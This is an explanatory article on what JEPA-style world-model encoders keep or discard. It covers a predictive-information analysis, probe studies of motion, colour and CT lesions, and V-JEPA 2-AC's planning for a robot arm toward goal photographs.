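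The derivation starts from the regulariser. If it works perfectly, the latents of every possible encoder follow the same bell-shaped distribution and so have the same entropy. The encoder can't reduce the prediction error by making its latents carry less. It can only choose latents whose present values leave less doubt about their next values. With the total entropy fixed, less remaining doubt means more mutual information. The latent and the complete set of features that can be read from it determine each other, so the same holds for the features:

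$$S^\star \in \underset{S\ \text{feasible}}{\arg\max}\ I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

- $S$ is a set of features, and $S^\star$ is the set that an ideally trained encoder represents.
- $Y_t(S)$ stands for the values of those features in the frame at time $t$.
- $I$ is the mutual information, so the whole expression is the predictive information of the set.
- A set is *feasible* if an encoder can represent it and its entropy is exactly the entropy of the latent.

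The predictive information of a feasible set equals the entropy of the latent minus two quantities:

$$I\big(Y_t;Y_{t+1}\big) = H(P) - \underbrace{H\big(Y_{t+1}\mid X_t\big)}_{\text{aleatoric uncertainty}} - \underbrace{I\big(X_t;Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t\big)}_{\text{predictive leakage}}$$

$H(P)$ is the fixed entropy of the latent, and $X_t$ is the complete current frame. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is the uncertainty about a feature set's next values that remains even when everything in the current frame is known. *Predictive leakage* is the extra uncertainty that results when the set omits a feature of the current frame that would help predict those values. The objective favours the feasible set with the smallest sum of the two.

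The proof assumes an idealised setting in which training reaches the optimum, the regulariser matches its target exactly, and the frames contain more information than the latent can hold. It also assumes that the prediction errors follow a bell curve with the same width in every direction. If they don't, lowering the error only raises a lower bound on the predictive information.

### A light and a cyclist, in bits

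Suppose a latent can hold exactly 2 bits. At each step, a traffic light shows red or green with equal probability, independently of its earlier colours. A cyclist rides or stops according to the light's colour one step earlier. The scene also has an unrelated coin, flipped at each step, and a two-bit pattern on a wall that never changes within a video. Each of the following sets has an entropy of 2 bits and fits in the latent.

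| Set of features | Aleatoric uncertainty | Predictive leakage | Predictive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Light and cyclist | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cyclist and unrelated coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Light and unrelated coin | 2 | 0 | 0 |

When the feature set contains the light and the cyclist, the light's next colour is unpredictable, which adds 1 bit of uncertainty. The cyclist's next move is certain because the light's present colour determines it. If the coin replaces the light in the set, the coin's next value also adds 1 bit. The cyclist's next move then adds another bit, which the light's colour would remove if the set included it, since the light is visible in the scene.

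The objective therefore favours the light over the unrelated coin, even though both are equally unpredictable. But if the fixed pattern is available, it fills the latent and leaves no room for the light or the cyclist. Even one fixed bit together with the unrelated coin has 1 bit of predictive information, the same as the light and the cyclist. If the cyclist obeyed the light only nine times in ten, the light and the cyclist would have just 0.53 bits, and the objective would favour the fixed bit and the coin.

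The calculation doesn't account for what depends on the light. A person crossing the road would rather know the state of the light than the pattern on the wall. The cue that Pendharkar used is like the unrelated coin because it doesn't help to predict anything else in the scene.

### Testing the set-level account

Levy and colleagues trained small JEPAs on sequences of collages made from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled photographs. They limited the latent to three numbers so that features would have to compete. The loss was 0.9 times the prediction error plus 0.1 times SIGReg, the regulariser that LeWorldModel uses. Except where noted below, they trained each configuration three times from different random starting points. They then used probes to find out which pictures could still be identified from the latent.

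In the traffic-light experiment, each collage contains two photographs and a small patch that is red or green at random. At every step, a new photograph replaces one of the two. With probability *q* the patch's colour determines which one, and otherwise the choice is random. As *q* rose from 0 to 1, the probe read the colour more accurately, even though the next colour was always random. The information the colour gives about the replacement grows slowly at first. At *q* = 0.5 the colour correctly indicates which photograph will be replaced 75 percent of the time, which is only 0.19 bits, compared with a full bit at *q* = 1.

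**Set switching.** Four photographs occupy positions A, B, C and D. A is paired with B, and C with D, and a photograph in one position can be copied to the other position in its pair at the next step. When Levy and colleagues raised the probability that C is copied to D from 0.6 to 1 and changed nothing else, the latent shifted from representing A and B better to representing C and D better.

**Capacity.** A and B compete with a larger ring of photographs, which are easier to predict on average. As the ring grew from 2 photographs to 16, the probes identified its photographs less accurately, and at 16 the latent represented A and B better than the ring in all three runs. With a weaker regulariser, the probes still became less accurate on the larger ring, but the latent represented A and B better than the ring in only one run of three.

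The other two experiments tried to steer the selection. In the first, an extra loss rewarded the encoder for keeping a coarse version of C. At the strongest setting, the probes read D almost as accurately as C, although nothing rewarded the encoder for keeping D. A and B became harder to read. This experiment had one run per setting. In the second, the predictor received C directly as an extra input. The latent then usually represented D better, but it also represented A better and B worse. The theory does not explain why A and B changed in opposite directions, because under the theory they are valuable only as a pair.

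Levy and colleagues suggest that an action works like this extra input, so a JEPA that receives a robot's actions should favour features that the robot affects, but they did not test real actions. Their experiments used a latent of three numbers on collages, so they support only the direction of each effect and give little idea of its size in a model trained on ordinary video.

### The time step decides what counts as predictable

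Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MotionJEPA*, trained LeWorldModel on a simulated game of Pong with a fast ball, two bats and a slowly changing score. They measured a powerful probe's error in recovering each element from the latent, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average.

| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, before any training | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
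| LeWorldModel, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned for this game | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

With the default settings, the model kept information about the score but none about the ball. It is less clear whether it kept the bats. *MotionJEPA* describes them as kept in the caption of an illustration, but the measurements indicate that they were not. An encoder with random weights contained most of the information about the ball, so training removed it. In another game, about a jumping dinosaur, the error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 and then rose back to 1 as the static scenery came to dominate the representation. This change was not visible in the training loss.

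Levy and colleagues attribute the Pong result to the time step. The score almost always stays the same from one frame to the next, so its present value nearly determines its next value. The ball moves, so its next position is harder to predict from its present one. Which features count as slow depends on how far apart the frames are. They derived this from their formula but did not test it by changing the time step.

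The time between frames can strongly affect how predictable a feature is. If a switch has two equally common positions and a 1 percent chance of flipping between one frame and the next, one frame gives 0.92 of a possible 1 bit of information about the switch's position in the next. If the model sees only every fiftieth frame, this falls to 0.10 bits, and the switch goes from being almost as predictable as a fixed pattern to being almost as unpredictable as noise. A stove knob, for instance, hardly ever turns between two consecutive frames, but a photograph taken in the morning gives little clue to its position in the evening.

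The ball in Pong was predictable in principle. The game is deterministic, and the predictor receives several past latents along with the actions, so it could have worked out the ball's path if the encoder had kept the ball. The latent also had 192 numbers to describe six quantities, so a shortage of room alone does not explain the loss. Tuning the weight of the regulariser recovered much of the information about the ball.

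Tuning did not always help. In a golf game with moving obstacles, the tuned model still lost the obstacles and most of the information about the ball but kept the static wood grain of the background. Blocking the gradient at the target, as V-JEPA does, didn't restore the lost information. MotionJEPA adds a second encoder that processes the difference between two consecutive frames. A small network has to predict this encoder's output from the latents of those two frames, which forces the latents to encode what changed. MotionJEPA kept every element in all three games with the same settings.

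The bias toward static features also affected planning. Karmann and colleagues gave four simulated control tasks a wood-textured background, with a different piece of wood in each attempt. On average, LeWorldModel succeeded in 20.4 percent of attempts and MotionJEPA in 81.8 percent.

### Conditions under which nothing gets lost

One theoretical result seems to contradict all of this. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that training of the LeJEPA kind can recover every variable that describes the world, up to a rotation. The rotation mixes the variables together but preserves all distances. The theorem has these conditions:

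- The variables are independent of each other, and so are their changes.
- Each variable follows a bell curve, and its distribution does not change over time.
- Each next value is ρ times the current value plus random noise, with the same ρ, between 0 and 1, for every variable.
- The latent has exactly as many numbers as the world has variables.
- The regulariser succeeds in giving the latent its intended distribution.

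Under the third and fourth conditions, every variable is equally predictable and there is room for all of them, so the training does not favour one over another. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, in a world that otherwise fits their general assumptions, only a bell curve guarantees this kind of recovery. In simulations that met the conditions, a linear readout recovered up to 1,024 variables almost perfectly.

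Klindt and colleagues extend the theorem to training that falls slightly short of the optimum, but the guarantee weakens when the world changes slowly. An encoder can then come close to the minimum loss and still be far from the true variables. If the loss exceeds its minimum by δ, the bound on the recovery error includes the term δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). For δ = 0.018, this term is 0.1 when ρ is 0.9 and 0.91 when ρ is 0.99.

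Their proof also suggests why a latent with plenty of room might lose a fast feature. It relies on distorted versions of a variable being less predictable than the variable itself. If a variable has a correlation of ρ from one step to the next, a suitable polynomial of degree *d* in that variable has a correlation of ρ^*d*, and polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated. The proof assumes that ρ is the same for every variable. If instead a slow variable has ρ = 0.99 and a fast one has ρ = 0.5, the slow variable provides 68 uncorrelated features that are each more predictable than the fast variable, because 0.99^68 is still slightly above 0.5. A regulariser that only forbids correlations would let all 68 into the latent before the fast variable.

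A regulariser that fully enforced the bell curve would rule out most of this, because the 68 features are uncorrelated but not independent. SIGReg aims for the full bell curve, but Das and Chaudhari found that LeJEPA does not reach it in practice. If training could fill the Pong model's 192 numbers with variations on the score, they may have had less room for other information than their count suggests. This is a conjecture from an idealised calculation.

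### What carries over to V-JEPA

Most of these results concern models that predict the next frame and use an explicit regulariser. V-JEPA does neither while its encoder is learning.

| Result | What the model predicts | What prevents collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Sobal and colleagues: fixed noise wins | Later frames | VICReg or SimCLR |
| Levy and colleagues: predictive closure | The next frame | SIGReg |
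| Karmann and colleagues: score kept, ball lost | The next frame | SIGReg |
| Klindt and colleagues: everything recovered | A related view, such as the next frame | A bell-curve constraint |
| Van Assel and colleagues: strong noise dropped | Another altered copy | A ban on correlations in the theory |
| Littwin and colleagues: high slopes favoured | The output of a target encoder | A target encoder |
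| V-JEPA | Regions hidden throughout a clip | A target encoder and a stop-gradient |

Levy and colleagues' argument requires a latent with fixed entropy, which the regulariser supplies. V-JEPA has no such term. *LeJEPA* lists I-JEPA's safeguard, a teacher network with a stop-gradient, separately from those that shape the statistics of the latents. Without fixed entropy, minimising the prediction error is no longer the same as maximising predictive information. Training may not minimise the error anyway, because the target changes during training. Littwin and colleagues study training that is closer to V-JEPA's, but only in linear networks.

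The mask makes a larger difference. The jar's handwritten label stays the same from frame to frame, so a model that predicts the next frame can copy it, and training favours the label as much as the fixed pattern on the wall. V-JEPA's mask leaves no earlier frame to copy from, which makes the label almost unpredictable. These experiments therefore don't imply that V-JEPA favours slow features, or that it keeps static backgrounds as the small models did.

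With V-JEPA's mask, features that extend across the picture, such as the lighting, the camera angle or the surface of a long worktop, are probably easy to predict because the visible patches also show them. So the shadow in the kitchen photograph is probably easier to predict than the label, regardless of which one matters to the person. This is an inference from how the mask works.

The idea that features gain value from each other should carry over better, because it does not depend on the time step. Under V-JEPA's mask, for example, steam can hint at the setting of a hidden knob. A detail that is hard to predict can also help predict others, so the encoder does not necessarily drop whatever it cannot predict.

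The new predictor in V-JEPA 2-AC learns to predict the next frame's latent. The encoder is frozen during this training, so the training can affect only which details the predictor averages out.

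## What trained encoders have been found to keep

Experiments on small models with a few known features can't show what a large model such as V-JEPA 2 retains, so researchers have also examined large models directly, mostly by generating pictures from their latents or training probes on them. Some tests use the encoder's latent, which is what matters for a goal photograph. Others use the predictor's output, which may lack a detail only because the predictor averaged it out.

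### Pictures generated from latents

The I-JEPA team trained a *diffusion model*, a network that turns random noise into an image in many small steps, to rebuild a photograph from a single vector that I-JEPA had produced for it. They then gave the model the vector of a new photograph with several samples of noise, and each sample produced a different picture. Features that all the pictures share should come from the vector, while the differences are presumably details that the vector did not specify and the diffusion model filled in.

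They did this first with the predictor's output for a hidden block. The pictures consistently showed the right part of the object, such as the back of a bird or the top of a car, in the right pose. Fine detail and background varied between pictures, as expected, since the predictor had no access to the block.

The second version of the test used the target encoder, which had processed the complete photograph. Again, objects and their poses stayed the same while fine detail and background varied. The team concluded that the encoder discards precise low-level detail and background information. They repeated the test with MSN, which trains an encoder to give the same latent to altered and partly masked copies of a photograph. The MSN pictures varied more, even in the pose, size and number of the objects. I-JEPA therefore seems to keep more of a scene's layout than a method that trains for invariance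 explicitly, though the two encoders also differed in architecture.

The experiment does not fully support the conclusion about discarded detail, because its vector was the average of the latents of all 256 patches. A detail confined to one patch contributed 1/256 of that average and could easily disappear. Bardes and colleagues found that a probe reading the average of V-JEPA's latents recognised the action in 56.7 percent of Kinetics-400 clips, while a probe that learned which patches to attend to reached 73.7 percent. On Something-Something v2 the scores were 50.1 and 66.2 percent. The second probe is also more powerful, but much of the information was evidently in the patches and hard to recover from the average. V-JEPA 2-AC compares latents patch by patch, so details that vanish from I-JEPA's average could still affect its energy.

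Bardes and colleagues generated pictures from V-JEPA too. Their diffusion model received only the predictions for the hidden regions of a clip, without any input from the visible regions. The generated regions still fitted the surrounding video, and objects moved consistently from frame to frame. Some objects also stayed the same after being partly covered. The objects and their exact positions varied between samples.

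Bardes and colleagues describe this as the predictor correctly capturing uncertainty about position. But V-JEPA's predictor returns a single latent for each hidden patch, so the variety in the pictures comes from the noise given to the diffusion model. The pictures show that the prediction doesn't determine every detail, but not which details the encoder keeps when the region is visible.

### Counting, distance and motion

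The I-JEPA team trained linear probes on frozen encoders to count the objects in computer-generated scenes and to estimate distance. The probes read the encoders' latents for complete images. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent.

| Training method | Counting | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 86.7 | 72.4 |
| MAE (rebuilds masked pixels) | 90.5 | 72.4 |
| data2vec (predicts latents of masked patches) | 85.3 | 71.3 |
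| DINO (matches altered copies) | 86.6 | 53.4 |
| iBOT (matches altered copies and predicts masked patches) | 85.7 | 62.8 |

I-JEPA is far better than DINO at judging distance, probably because DINO's altered copies include crops at different scales. An encoder trained to represent small and large crops alike can lose information about how near an object is. Pixel reconstruction gave the best result on counting, so I-JEPA either lost a little of the information needed for counting or made it harder for a linear probe to read.

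More varied training images raised I-JEPA's scores to 88.6 and 75.0 percent. A larger encoder trained on the same images scored 86.7 and 73.0 percent. The I-JEPA team suggests that the larger encoder's patches, 16 pixels wide instead of 14, hurt its performance on local tasks. V-JEPA 2 also uses 16-pixel patches.

Assran and colleagues trained probes on the latents of V-JEPA 2's encoder for three tasks that depend on motion and three that depend mainly on appearance. They compared the encoder with DINOv2, trained on images without labels, and SigLIP2, trained on images paired with text. The table shows two tasks of each kind.

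| Encoder | Something-Something v2 (motion) | Diving-48 (motion) | Kinetics-400 (appearance) | ImageNet (appearance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, 384 pixels | 77.3 | 90.2 | 87.3 | 85.1 |
| V-JEPA 2, 256 pixels | 75.3 | 90.1 | 86.6 | 84.6 |
| DINOv2, 256 pixels | 50.7 | 82.5 | 83.6 | 86.1 |
| SigLIP2, 256 pixels | 49.9 | 75.3 | 87.3 | 88.0 |

At equal resolution, V-JEPA 2 leads DINOv2 by 24.6 points on Something-Something v2, which tests motion recognition, and trails it by 1.5 points on ImageNet. Part of the lead on motion comes from the encoders' design, because the image encoders process each frame separately and only the probe can detect motion across frames. The models were also trained on different data, and Assran and colleagues caution that the scores compare whole systems, not training methods.

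Predicting latents does not by itself explain V-JEPA's weaker ImageNet score, because I-JEPA also predicts latents and does well on appearance. In the evaluation by Bardes and colleagues, the best V-JEPA model reached 77.4 percent on ImageNet and 72.6 percent on iNaturalist, where the probe has to tell similar species apart in photographs. I-JEPA reached 84.4 and 85.7 percent, though at a higher resolution. Bardes and colleagues suspect that their video datasets lacked the visual variety of large image collections.

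The later results fit that explanation. V-JEPA 2 learned from 22 million samples, compared with 2 million for V-JEPA, and still images from ImageNet had a quarter of the training weight. In one evaluation, ImageNet accuracy rose from 80.0 percent for V-JEPA to 83.8 percent for a V-JEPA 2 encoder of the same size. V-JEPA 2 also trained for longer, so the data may not account for the whole gain.

These scores don't show which other details an encoder keeps. If ImageNet's label for a photograph is "coffee mug", a probe that predicts "coffee mug" is scored as correct whether or not the latent also contains the chip in the rim or the name printed on the side. An encoder could be invariant to all handwriting with almost no drop in its scores.

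Assran and colleagues also tested V-JEPA 2 on Epic-Kitchens-100, which contains 100 hours of cooking video filmed from the cook's point of view in 45 kitchens. The probe must predict the action that will begin one second after a clip ends. It gets credit if the right action is among its five best guesses, and the score is averaged over the action categories.

| Model | Verb | Noun | Whole action |
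|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, 384 pixels | 63.6 | 57.1 | 39.7 |
| PlausiVL, the best earlier model | 55.6 | 54.2 | 27.6 |

V-JEPA 2 leads by 8 points in predicting what the person will do and by about 3 points in predicting which object they will do it to. This difference resembles the split between motion and appearance. The probe uses both the encoder's latent of the clip and the predictor's output for the coming moment, so it could name the wrong object because the encoder lost a detail, because the predictor averaged one out, or because the cook's next move was impossible to predict.

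The same team connected the encoder to a language model and trained the combined model to answer questions about videos. It scored 84.0 percent on PerceptionTest and 76.9 percent on TempCompass, the best results at the time for language models with about 8 billion weights. The encoder had learned without any text, so this is good evidence that its latents are broadly useful. But each score combines results from many questions, and a language model can sometimes guess an answer from the wording.

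The I-JEPA probes and the six V-JEPA 2 classification tasks don't test whether a latent contains the words on a label, the colour of a particular object or the setting of a switch. The scores for distance and motion make it likely that V-JEPA 2's latent of the kitchen photograph contains the mug's position, but they don't show whether it contains the setting of the stove knob or the handwriting on the jar.

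### Whether the encoder registers colour and brightness

Garrido, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Leveraging World Models in Visual Representation Learning*, extended I-JEPA to photographs whose colours change between the context and the target, and measured how this affected one kind of detail. They called the approach Image World Models.

The training program randomly changes a photograph's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and the target encoder processes the result. The program makes the context by changing the colours again, and sometimes also blurring the picture, removing its colour or inverting its bright areas. It then masks four blocks, as in I-JEPA. The predictor predicts the target's latents for the masked patches, and it may also receive the *settings*, a list of numbers describing how the colours of the two versions differ.

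The predictor needs the settings to predict the target's colours. Without them, it can't determine how bright the target is, just as it can't determine the position of a hidden knob. Given the settings, it can calculate the target's latent from the context's, provided that the encoder registers brightness.

To test whether the predictor could do this, Garrido and colleagues made 256 altered versions of a photograph. They gave the predictor the latent of the unaltered photograph and the settings used to make one version, then ranked all 256 by how close their latents were to its prediction. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct version. It is 1 if the correct version always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

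The score was 0.00 without the settings and 0.79 or 0.82 with them, depending on how the predictor received them. Giving the predictor the settings was not always enough, because the strength of the changes and the number of layers in the predictor also mattered.

| Changes during training | Predictor with 12 layers | Predictor with 18 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate colour changes | 0.11 | 0.25 |
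| The same, plus blur, removal of colour and inversion | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| The same, with stronger colour changes | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The score measures the predictor's output, but a score of 0.85 also means that the encoder registers colour and brightness, because the correct version can only rank first if the 256 versions have different latents. A low score is harder to interpret. I-JEPA scores 0.00 because its predictor never receives the settings, but its encoder might still register colour.

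Garrido and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the encoders' latents to classify ImageNet photographs. They call the model that scored 0.09 invariant and the one that scored 0.79 *equivariant*, meaning that a change in the picture changes the latent in a way the predictor can calculate. A linear probe reached 74.5 percent accuracy on the invariant encoder and 67.5 percent on the equivariant one. A more powerful probe narrowed the gap, reaching 77.0 and 75.1 percent. On the model that scored 0.85, in the last row of the table, the linear probe reached only 34.3 percent, but the more powerful probe still reached 71.0 percent.

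They conclude that encoders differ less in how good their latents are than in how easily a probe can extract information from them. They think an encoder removes what a weak predictor can't predict, and can keep more if the predictor is strong. This supports the designers' claim that JEPAs drop what can't be predicted, since the invariant encoder appears to have lost colour information that the task made hard to predict. But what counted as unpredictable depended on the predictor's depth and the numbers it received, even though the photographs were the same throughout.

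Judging from its training procedure, V-JEPA 2 probably registers the overall lighting of a photograph. Its training doesn't recolour the context or the target, so it lacks the pressure that produced the invariant encoder. Image World Models change the colours of a whole picture at once, so they provide little evidence about whether an encoder would keep the colour of a single jar.

### Lesions that the context does not predict

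The most thorough study of how a JEPA handles details that matter comes from medicine. Organs are in roughly the same places in every patient, but a lesion can appear in one liver and not another. Drexel and colleagues, whose lemma concerns details that the context doesn't determine, trained TAP-JEPA on 113,611 CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis. It uses a target encoder and an absolute error, as V-JEPA does, and divides each scan into cubes 24 millimetres wide.

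They then froze the model and replayed its training procedure on 1,863 new abdominal scans and 950 new chest scans in which annotators had marked the lesions. For each scan they drew 1,600 masks, which left about 16 percent of the body visible. Across seven kinds of lesion, 61.5 to 81.4 percent of the cases that remained after cropping were completely hidden, so the predictor had to infer them from their surroundings. The nearest visible tissue was typically 20 to 25 millimetres away. Lesions occupied only 0.4 to 7 of every 1,000 hidden patches, depending on the kind.

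Drexel and colleagues trained separate linear probes to detect lesions and to identify anatomical structures at the same hidden patches. One set of probes took as input the target encoder's latents, computed from the complete scan, and another set took the predictor's output. Their score, Skill, is 0 if a probe does no better than guessing from how often the finding occurs, and 1 if it is perfect.

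| What the probe detects | Target encoder's latent | Predictor's output |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions, abdominal scans | 0.434 | 0.298 |
| Lesions, chest scans | 0.341 | 0.243 |
| Lesions, average | 0.388 | 0.271 |
| Anatomy, abdominal scans | 0.886 | 0.820 |
| Anatomy, chest scans | 0.956 | 0.925 |
| Anatomy, average | 0.921 | 0.873 |

The average score fell by 30 percent for lesions and 5 percent for anatomy. Some of the information that remains in the prediction could come from position alone, since a patch's place in the body helps identify its organ. Drexel and colleagues therefore also measured the loss relative to a probe that received only positions and information about the mask. By that measure, prediction lost 36.7 percent of the usable signal for lesions and 11.2 percent for anatomy in the abdominal scans, and 31.8 and 6.2 percent in the chest scans.

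Drexel and colleagues also paired each lesion with a healthy region of the same shape in the same organ, and drew a line through the target encoder's latents with healthy tissue at 0 and the lesion at 1. Overall, the predicted latents lay at about 0.65 for lesions and about 0.14 for healthy tissue, so prediction roughly halved the distance between them, mostly by making lesions resemble healthy tissue. The same thing happens to a hidden stove knob when the predictor predicts the more common setting.

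Prediction removed 72.4 percent of the separation for liver lesions but only 17.9 percent for lung scarring. For kidney lesions, healthy tissue moved toward the lesion more than the lesion moved toward healthy tissue. The loss of separation was larger when the nearest visible tissue was farther away, rising for liver lesions from 67.4 percent at distances under 24 millimetres to 83.4 percent at 96 millimetres or more.

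These results describe the predictor's output and mostly reflect averaging out, since the probes did find lesions in the latents of the complete scans. The starting score was 0.388 for lesions and 0.921 for anatomy, which might mean that the target encoder captures lesions poorly. The gap could also arise because lesions are much rarer than organs, a small one may fill only a little of a 24-millimetre cube, and the two scores cover different sets of patches.

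Another test bears more directly on what the encoder has a reason to keep. Drexel and colleagues left a lesion visible, replaced its latents with the average for healthy tissue in the same organ, and measured how much worse the predictor became at predicting hidden regions 24 to 96 millimetres away. They then did the same with a matched healthy region. Replacing the healthy region worsened predictions more for all six kinds of lesion. The difference was statistically reliable for four of them, at 12.6 to 27.3 percent of the increase in error from replacing healthy tissue.

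A visible lesion is therefore less useful than ordinary tissue for predicting its surroundings. As with the label on the jar, encoding it helps little, at least for this kind of prediction. The effects are small, between 0.6 and 2.4 percent of the whole loss, and they weakened or reversed when Drexel and colleagues replaced the latents only partially or looked at targets immediately around the region.

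### High diagnostic scores and missing lesions

Despite all this, the frozen TAP-JEPA encoder is good at classifying scans. Drexel and colleagues trained probes on its latents of complete scans to detect findings, and measured the probability that a scan with a finding scores higher than a scan without it. On chest scans from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training, TAP-JEPA reached 0.759, compared with 0.760 for VoxelFM, also trained without labels, and 0.766 for COLIPRI, which learned from scans paired with radiologists' reports. On abdominal scans, TAP-JEPA reached 0.871, ahead of 0.867 for Merlin, which learned from reports and health records, and 0.838 for VoxelFM.

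These results show that an encoder trained to predict latents can still be useful for diagnosis. They don't show that the latents contain information about the lesions themselves, because a scan-level label only indicates that a finding is present somewhere, and the probe can use anything that correlates with it.

Drexel and colleagues trained probes that pool the latents of all patches into one score per scan, then deleted the latents of every patch that overlapped a marked lesion. This narrowed the gap between the scores of positive and negative scans by at most 0.45 percent for liver and kidney lesions, lung scarring, and nodules or masses. The probe for kidney lesions was one of the best, with a Skill of 0.584, and its gap narrowed by 0.18 percent. The largest reduction was 10.47 percent, for collapsed or fluid-filled lung tissue.

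The probes may have relied on clues outside the lesions. For five of the seven kinds of lesion, probes that received only the scanner's settings, or only the patient's other findings, reached between 0.68 and 1.24 times the Skill of the probes that read the encoder's output. A patient with kidney lesions may have other visible problems, and hospitals may scan suspected cases differently.

But a transformer mixes information between patches, so the neighbours of a deleted patch may still carry traces of the lesion. If they do, the deletion test misses information that the encoder has kept but spread across patches. Drexel and colleagues restrict their claim to direct dependence on the deleted latents, and suggest tracing the information through the encoder's earlier layers.

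Drexel and colleagues also did not train a second model on the same scans with another objective, so their study can't show how much of the weakness is specific to JEPAs. They cite a 2026 comparison by Chevli and colleagues in which small, low-contrast findings remained hard for CT models to detect whatever the training objective. They also cite work by Ivezić and colleagues on ultrasound and microscope images of tissue, in which some objectives favoured overall anatomy and others favoured localised signs of disease. A detail's size and contrast probably matter along with its predictability. This could affect goal images too, since a stove knob is small in a photograph of a whole kitchen.

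## How V-JEPA 2-AC plans toward a photograph

V-JEPA 2-AC can plan using only the information its encoder keeps. Assran and colleagues introduced it alongside V-JEPA 2 in June 2025. They froze the encoder, trained a new predictor on recordings of a robot arm, and tested the system in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data.

### A predictor for robot movements

The recordings come from Droid, a dataset of short videos in which people remotely control a Franka Panda, a table-mounted robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. Assran and colleagues used the video and the arm's position readings but no information about the task or whether the attempt succeeded, so the training data included failed attempts. They discarded videos shorter than four seconds, which left about 23,000 recordings totaling under 62 hours.

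Each training example is a four-second clip of 16 frames. The predictor receives three things for each frame:

- **The latent of the frame.** The encoder turns each frame, on its own, into 16 by 16 by 1,408 numbers.
- **The state of the arm.** This consists of seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open.
- **The action.** This is the change in those seven numbers between this frame and the next.

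V-JEPA 2 got its best results relative to other encoders on recognising motion, but its input was whole clips. A single frame contains no motion, so its latent can't either. The predictor has to infer motion from the latents of successive frames, and a goal photograph cannot specify that something should be moving, such as a fan that should be running.

The predictor is a transformer with 24 layers and about 300 million weights, roughly a third as many as the encoder. It predicts the latent of the next frame from the actions, arm states and latents up to the present. Training minimizes the sum of two losses. The *teacher-forcing loss* measures the absolute error of each next-frame prediction when all the earlier latents come from real frames. The *rollout loss* covers two steps. The predictor predicts the latent of one frame and uses it as input to predict the next, and the loss compares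 the second prediction with the real latent. The rollout loss prepares the predictor for longer plans, where it must predict from its own output.

To inspect the predictions, Assran and colleagues trained another network to turn latents back into pictures. In one test, they gave the predictor the same arm movements twice, once with the gripper closed around a cup and once with it open. The cup moved with the arm in the first case and stayed in place in the second. In a longer prediction, the shelf and the untouched objects didn't change, but the cup ended up slightly lower than in the real recording.

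Pictures made directly from the encoder's latents showed the arm and the objects clearly but had blurry backgrounds. The team attributes some of the blur to the small size of the network that made the pictures. That network learned by minimising squared error, so it would also blur any detail it couldn't recover from the latent. We therefore can't tell from the blur whether the encoder had dropped the background detail.

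### Searching for the next movement

The planner scores a possible sequence of actions by the energy:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T};\,z_k,s_k,z_g)=\big\|P(\hat a_{1:T};\,s_k,z_k)-z_g\big\|_1$$

- $\hat a_{1:T}$ is the sequence of $T$ actions under consideration.
- $z_k$ is the latent of the current camera frame, and $s_k$ is the current state of the arm.
- $z_g$ is the goal latent.
- $P(\hat a_{1:T};\,s_k,z_k)$ is the latent that the predictor expects after the last action.
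- The bars with the subscript 1 again mean the sum of the absolute differences, here over the whole latent.

To find actions with a low energy, the planner uses the *cross-entropy method*, a search procedure that repeatedly samples candidates and narrows the search around the best ones. It works like this:

1. The planner sets up a bell curve for each number in each action, centred at first on zero, which means no movement.
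2. It draws 800 candidate sequences from these curves.
3. The predictor computes the latent that each candidate would lead to.
4. The planner calculates the 800 energies and keeps the 10 candidates with the lowest.
5. It moves each bell curve to the average of those 10 candidates and sets its width to match their spread.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has done ten rounds, then takes the centres of the final curves as its plan.
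7. The robot carries out the first action of the plan, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

Suppose an action were one number and the right movement were 5 centimetres to the left, or −5. The planner draws −7, −4, −1, 2, 3 and 6 and keeps the two with the lowest energy. If the energy grows with the distance from −5, these are −7 and −4. The next bell curve is centred on −5.5 and much narrower than the first, so most of the new candidates land near the right answer.

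The method only needs to calculate a candidate's energy, so it works with any predictor. It can settle on a poor plan if the first rounds contain no good candidates. Taking a new picture after every action partly compensates for this, because the planner can correct an imprecise movement at the next step.

In the robot trials, Assran and colleagues set $T$ to 1, so the system planned only one action ahead. They also capped each movement at about 13 centimetres because the predictor's training data contained few larger ones.

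### Results in two laboratories

The team used the same weights in both laboratories, each with a Franka arm and one ordinary low-resolution camera. Each laboratory ran ten trials per task, varying factors such as the object's position and the arm's starting pose. The comparison system, Octo, learns to imitate recorded actions and does not search. Its developers had trained it on over a million robot recordings, and the team trained it further on all of Droid with goal photographs. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the two laboratories.

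| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Move to a position while holding a cup | 75 | 15 |
| Move to a position while holding a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65 | 10 |

V-JEPA 2-AC is far ahead on most tasks that involve handling an object. However, each figure comes from only 20 trials, and the two laboratories' results sometimes differed. One laboratory placed the box successfully in eight of ten trials, and the other in five of ten. Eight successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent.

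Picking up and placing succeeded more often than grasping alone, which is odd because a robot has to grasp an object before it can place it. The pick-and-place trials may have had easier starting positions or more helpful photographs, and some of the gap could be chance.

Grasping seems to have been difficult mostly because it required precision. The robot usually grasped the cup by putting one finger inside and pinching the rim, so a small error made it miss. It could hold the box in more ways, but first had to open the gripper wide enough.

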